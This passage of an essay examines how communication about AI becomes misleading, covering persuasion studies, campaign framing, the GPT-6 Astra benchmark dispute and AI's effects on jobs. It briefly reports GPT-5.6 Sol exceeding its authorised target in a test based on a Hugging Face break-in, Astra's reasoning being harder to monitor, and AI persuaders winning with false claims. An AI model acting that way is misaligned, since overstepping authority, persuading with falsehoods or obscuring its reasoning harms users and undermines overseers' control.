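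The largest study also found only a small benefit from personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

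### More facts, less accuracy

Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that has to produce dozens of supporting facts may run out of true ones. Participants could therefore find the conversations more informative even though a larger share of the claims were false.

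Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work, which was first published in June 2026. Members of the public held written conversations about British policies with an AI or a human persuader, without learning which. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

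| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was closely related to how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true.

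Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied (0.05). So audiences can't be relied on to enforce Blastland and colleagues' rules, and accuracy depends on whoever writes the message or instructs the AI.

In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people £1 that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither effect was detectable. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

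These results give a group that wants to warn people about AI little reason to tell each audience a different story. A persuasive chatbot would probably be more effective, but people would be learning about the dangers of AI from a machine that persuades equally well with false claims.

### Talking about jobs when the fear is extinction

Some campaigns tailor the subject as well as the wording. Trippenbach and colleagues, who take the risk of extinction seriously, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because those themes did best in their message test. Every statement in such a campaign may be true, so the objection is to what the campaigners leave out.

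Supporters of the approach can say that it addresses concerns people already have. Job losses and harm to children are real problems, and someone who fears extinction can care about them too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 1995 that people often agree on a law without agreeing on the reasons for it, and that this is how divided societies reach decisions. A rule that makes companies test chatbots before teenagers use them protects teenagers even if its sponsors worry more about extinction. Similarly, health campaigners tell young people that smoking causes bad breath, although they mainly want to prevent cancer, and few people would call that deceitful.

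But young smokers already know about cancer, whereas a woman who reads a leaflet about AI and jobs may not know that its publishers think AI could kill her. This can affect what she is agreeing to. Suppose the leaflet asks her to support a licence for training very large AI models. The licence might reduce the risk of catastrophe but do little for office workers, who might gain more from retraining. If she supports it to save her job, the publishers have used her worry for a purpose she doesn't know about. The omission matters much less when the proposed law would solve the problem the leaflet describes. It also matters less when a group's public reason is its main one, as seems true when the FrameWorks Institute recommends messages about justice.

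A second objection comes from the campaigners' own beliefs. If they are right about extinction, that risk is the most important thing they could tell her about. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message. That is a strong claim, given that most Americans in the Rethink Priorities survey endorsed the statement on extinction. If the claim is wrong, the campaign is withholding its main argument from people who could judge it for themselves.

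Trippenbach and colleagues also go beyond choosing a theme when they recommend stories such as the death of Adam Raine for raising AI's salience, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that his death may make people think suicides linked to chatbots are more common than they are, because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic). Telling parents about a real death can be a good way to explain a danger, but using the story because it may make them overestimate that danger is choosing facts for their effect. A campaigner could avoid this by adding what is known about how often such deaths happen, or that nobody knows.

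### What disclosure would settle

In 1997, the philosopher John Rawls proposed that people could argue from beliefs they don't share, to show others that those beliefs support a policy, as long as they were sincere and openly explained what they were doing. A campaign about jobs might do this in two sentences: "We also believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which is why we started this group. You don't have to agree with us to support this law."

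Such a statement would answer the charge of hiding the main reason if it reached the people who saw the message. Trippenbach and colleagues describe their strategy openly, but few people who see an advertisement about jobs will read their paper. Disclosure would also let readers check whether the proposed law suits their own reasons or only the group's.

Warning people that a message has been matched to them probably wouldn't make it much less persuasive. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed 1,767 people political ads, some of which matched their personality. In the first of three studies, people rated the matching ads 2.68 out of 5 for persuasiveness and the others 2.47. When a pop-up warned them that an ad seemed to suit their personality, the rating was 2.66. The warning made no practical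 difference in the other two studies either.

Campaigners can take this as a reason to disclose, since honesty may do them little harm. It also means that disclosure gives the audience little protection, and it doesn't correct a misleading figure or a story that makes a rare event seem common. But the pop-ups concerned the style of an ad, and learning that a jobs campaign is really about extinction could shock people more.

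A campaign could measure this with its own petition. It could show the disclosure to a random half of its readers before they sign, and to the other half just afterwards, with an offer to remove their names. The number who withdrew would show how many signatures in that half depended on withholding the disclosure. If hardly anyone did, the campaign would know that support for its jobs message didn't depend on hiding anything.

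## How does communication about AI become too optimistic?

Chief executives who sell AI have a reason to make it sound better than it is, and so do ministers who want investment and teachers who don't want to frighten a class. Sometimes they claim that a system can do more than anyone has shown it can do. At other times they present benefits as certain and risks as under control, or leave out the risks because they assume the audience couldn't cope with them.

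### Two scores on one test

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, meaning that the test has almost nothing left to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. Players have to work out each game's rules and goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

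ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own way of managing what the model remembers. In the standard set-up, Astra had the same plain interface as every other model and carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations.

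OpenAI had a serious argument for using its own settings. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. A person who had to work out the point of a game again before each move would also play badly. ChatGPT keeps this information, so OpenAI argued that tests should let its models keep it as well.

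| Model and games | Standard set-up | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unpublished games | 7.8% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both of Astra's scores are accurate. The lower one compares it with other models under the same conditions, and the higher one shows how well it can do with the settings OpenAI recommends to customers. But OpenAI's results table put Astra's 99.9% beside standard set-up scores of 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with two changed settings but omits its 62.7% score from the standard set-up. Someone who read only the table would think Astra had scored nearly 13 times as high as Sol, when the like-for-like figure is 8 times, which is still an enormous improvement.

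The comparison with Claude is unfair for the same reason. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness (the software around a model) that got Claude Opus 5 through every level. A model can clear every level and still lose points for wasted moves, but Claude's 30.2% evidently had a lot to do with its set-up.

The Next Web's headline overcorrects, though. Sol scored only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it the same kind of help, although on different games, so the settings alone can't explain Astra's result, which must also reflect a much better model.

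### What a fair headline needs

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), published on launch day, shows that a short headline can be accurate. General readers may not know what a benchmark or an adapter is, so a newspaper might prefer "New AI scores 63% on puzzle test, or 99.9% with its maker's memory settings". This gives both scores and the reason they differ. If the headline also mentions another model, the two models' scores have to come from the same set-up.

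Reporting only the lower score, 63%, would mislead in the other direction. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because most people use more moves than the scoring rewards. Without that figure, readers who learn that people can solve all the games might conclude that Astra is well below human level.

A fair headline also shouldn't turn a test score into a claim about general intelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that people may look back on "about this time", and perhaps this model, as when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI roughly means AI that can learn and reason as broadly as a person. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but doesn't claim it is AGI, because the games, unlike real life, have fixed rules and goals.

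OpenAI's announcement also calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But on an independent intelligence index from the company Artificial Analysis, included in the announcement's results table, Astra scored 61.2, lower than the 65.7 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI could point to other tests on which Astra led, but then the claim depends on which tests a reader thinks measure intelligence.

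Some of the published figures also changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that it was making corrections and that most results vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, wondered about "benchmaxxing", or running a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Some of the changes, however, favoured Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI found late changes unsurprising. He suggested that companies state what they changed whenever they revise a score, which would help readers tell a correction from a search for a better number.

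Journalists can repeat a flattering comparison without meaning to promote anyone. The Next Web admits that its launch story compared 99.9% with 7.8% without explaining the difference.

### Certain benefits and manageable risks

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told a technology conference in Paris in June 2026 that AI would create a labor shortage. He argued that people have endless things they want to do, and that AI will remove the barriers that stop them (Gioino, 2026, *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’*). As reported, his forecast included no date, number or probability. Bezos had co-founded an AI company worth roughly $41 billion. He didn't discuss the more than 115,000 layoffs at technology companies that year, although Amazon was among the companies that had cited AI as a reason for cuts.

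Sam Altman made a more modest claim in May. He said he was "delighted to be wrong" about AI because he had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Current evidence can support this claim because it is about what has happened so far. It doesn't settle what happens next, or who gains. In March, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Altman's view that nobody knew what to do about AI's effect on the balance between workers and owners.

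The best-known evidence on young workers partly supports Altman. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace.

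Most of the resulting 19% gap seems to come from employers hiring fewer young workers, but the figure is easy to misread as the share who lost their jobs to AI. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists say they can't yet establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains after they account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of it also appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

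Other researchers find no such effect, or a different cause:

- *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a Danish study in which AI adoption was not the main reason for falling employment among young workers. It also cites an analysis of American survey data by Chandar, one of the three economists above, that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations.
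- The Yale Budget Lab found no meaningful change in the mix of occupations, or in how long people in exposed jobs stayed unemployed, up to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*.
- The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He suspects remote work.
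- EPI's *Class of 2026*, from an American think tank, notes that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI.

Google economists blamed interest rates for the decline among young workers, according to Fortune (2026). Google sells AI, so it has an interest in that answer. But several of the researchers above, who have no such obvious motive, also doubt that AI is responsible.

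None of these studies shows the shortage that Bezos predicts, with more jobs than people to fill them. Some signs are encouraging, but they fall far short of that. Axios reports that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed rose by 18% in a year while openings in general fell, and a table in *The Capability Transfer* (2026) shows that employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026.

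Bezos was talking about the future, so today's figures can't prove him wrong. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses come before job creation, in which case the early evidence would look bad even if he were right. An honest optimist would add that jobs created years from now don't help a 23-year-old who has to pay rent today.

Axios concludes that the truth probably lies between the executives' positions. That may be so, but two companies' public statements aren't evidence that the truth lies between them. A fairer summary for a student would be that AI has not caused mass unemployment, that young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind, that economists disagree about whether AI is the reason, and that nobody knows whether new jobs will make up for any losses.

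Companies can make risks sound more manageable than they are by reporting a good safety result without its limits. In its announcement, OpenAI described a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. That is good news, but readers also need to know how many times OpenAI ran the test, because a model that never misbehaves in 50 attempts could still have a true misbehaviour rate of around 6%. To its credit, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, but it did so much further down the announcement, where many people will not see it.

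### Lessons and advertisements that AI companies pay for

People who leave out risks often believe they are protecting their audience. Officials have long worried that frank warnings would cause panic, yet the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for decades, found that panic was rare. Caution is more justified with children, but teachers need to know about a risk before they can decide how much to tell their students.

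AI companies now pay for some of that training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI promised $10 million, including $2 million in technical help and other resources, and Anthropic promised $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, roughly one in ten in the United States, so the pledges come to about $58 per teacher.

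The union presented the academy as a way for teachers to learn how AI works and how to use it "wisely, safely and ethically". At a workshop in New York around the time of the launch, teachers practised using AI to write lesson plans and emails. These skills save time, and the union argues that teachers will have more influence over AI in schools if they take part. But the academy's sponsors also sell AI to schools, and a teacher who has learned on one company's product may well recommend it.

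In 2023, the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British educational charity, launched a set of lessons called Experience AI with Google DeepMind. Google's charitable arm later gave $10 million to expand it. The material covers bias, and the foundation advises teachers against describing AI as if it were human, so company money hasn't prevented criticism of the technology. The safety lessons deal with personal data, misinformation and the responsible use of chatbots. Pupils can reduce these risks by behaving sensibly. Risks that depend on how a company builds and tests its models are harder to fit into such lessons, and might also be the most awkward for a sponsor.

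There seems to be no independent review of how either programme treats risk. A 1995 study suggests why one would be useful. Consumers Union, an American organisation, examined company-sponsored teaching materials on subjects from nutrition to the environment and judged nearly 80% of them biased or incomplete. AI materials may be better. A reviewer could check whether a course mentions any failure of its sponsor's products, and whether it ever advises teachers not to use AI for a task. For example, an OpenAI-funded lesson on AI agents ought to mention the break-in at Hugging Face.

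Viewers expect advertisements to be one-sided but still accurate. Before the 2025 Super Bowl, Google released an advertisement in which its Gemini model wrote a product description for a cheese seller in Wisconsin. The description included the claim that Gouda made up 50% to 60% of the cheese eaten worldwide, which Google removed after a blogger questioned it. The same year, the American advertising industry's self-regulator reviewed Microsoft's claim that up to 75% of people who used its Copilot assistant said it made them more productive. The regulator decided that this showed how productive people felt rather than how productive they were, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim.

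Some AI advertising is aimed at lawmakers. In November 2025 Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund called Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign to promote AI's benefits and call for one national policy instead of separate state laws. The fund's backers include Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. American television advertisements for AI generally don't have to mention its risks, whereas those for prescription drugs have to mention the main side effects.

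Not all of the industry's advertising is cheerful. Anthropic, for example, has used images of a burning house and tombstones. Where the industry has tried to reassure the public, it hasn't visibly worked. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has risen by 7 percentage points since 2024.

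### The case for optimism

A writer who mentioned only dangers would also mislead people, because some of AI's benefits are well established. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the results of a randomized Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Doctors with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. A health service has good reason to be optimistic when it tells patients about this trial.

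Fear can also harm people by keeping them from something useful. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and electricity prices rose. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that reduced heating caused more deaths than the accident itself. A patient who refuses AI-supported screening because of a story about rogue agents would make a similar mistake.

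Roniger's experiment suggests that hope can also support action. But her hopeful article explained the danger too, so the result supports adding hope to a warning, not replacing the warning with hope.

### One test for hope and alarm

An optimistic claim is warranted when it is no stronger than the evidence for it. A writer can check this by adding the details the claim leaves out, such as who benefits, by how much, by when, how likely this is and under what conditions, and seeing whether the evidence still supports it. She can then ask whether she would accept equally good evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, if she accepts a company founder's undated forecast as enough to show that AI will create jobs, she should also accept a worried engineer's undated forecast that it will destroy them.

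| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| AI finds more breast cancers | It did in a large randomised trial of screening in Sweden |
| Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 | It does with OpenAI's context management, but scores 62.7% in the standard set-up |
| AI will create a labour shortage | It might, but no shortage has appeared and nobody can say when one would |
| AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs | Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, and AI may be one cause |
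| Astra's 99.9% proves that AI has overtaken people | With that set-up, it used fewer moves than the typical person on nearly all levels of some puzzle games |

The last two claims are, or could be, alarming, and they fail for the same reasons as the optimistic ones above. A campaigner who wants to halt AI development has as much reason as OpenAI's marketing department to quote the 99.9% and leave out the 62.7%. Companies themselves may exaggerate AI's effect on jobs. Altman has accused some of "AI washing", which means blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

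Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years is easier to check than Bezos's forecast because it includes a number and a deadline. No measured job loss so far comes close to half, but the deadline is still years away. Anyone who repeats the warning should mention both facts.

Claims about extinction are harder to check, so a speaker who gives a probability should say whose judgement it is. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is as certain as anything Bezos said. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are that confident and that a milder title would misstate their view. This would pass the test as long as they also tell readers that most AI researchers consider extinction much less likely.
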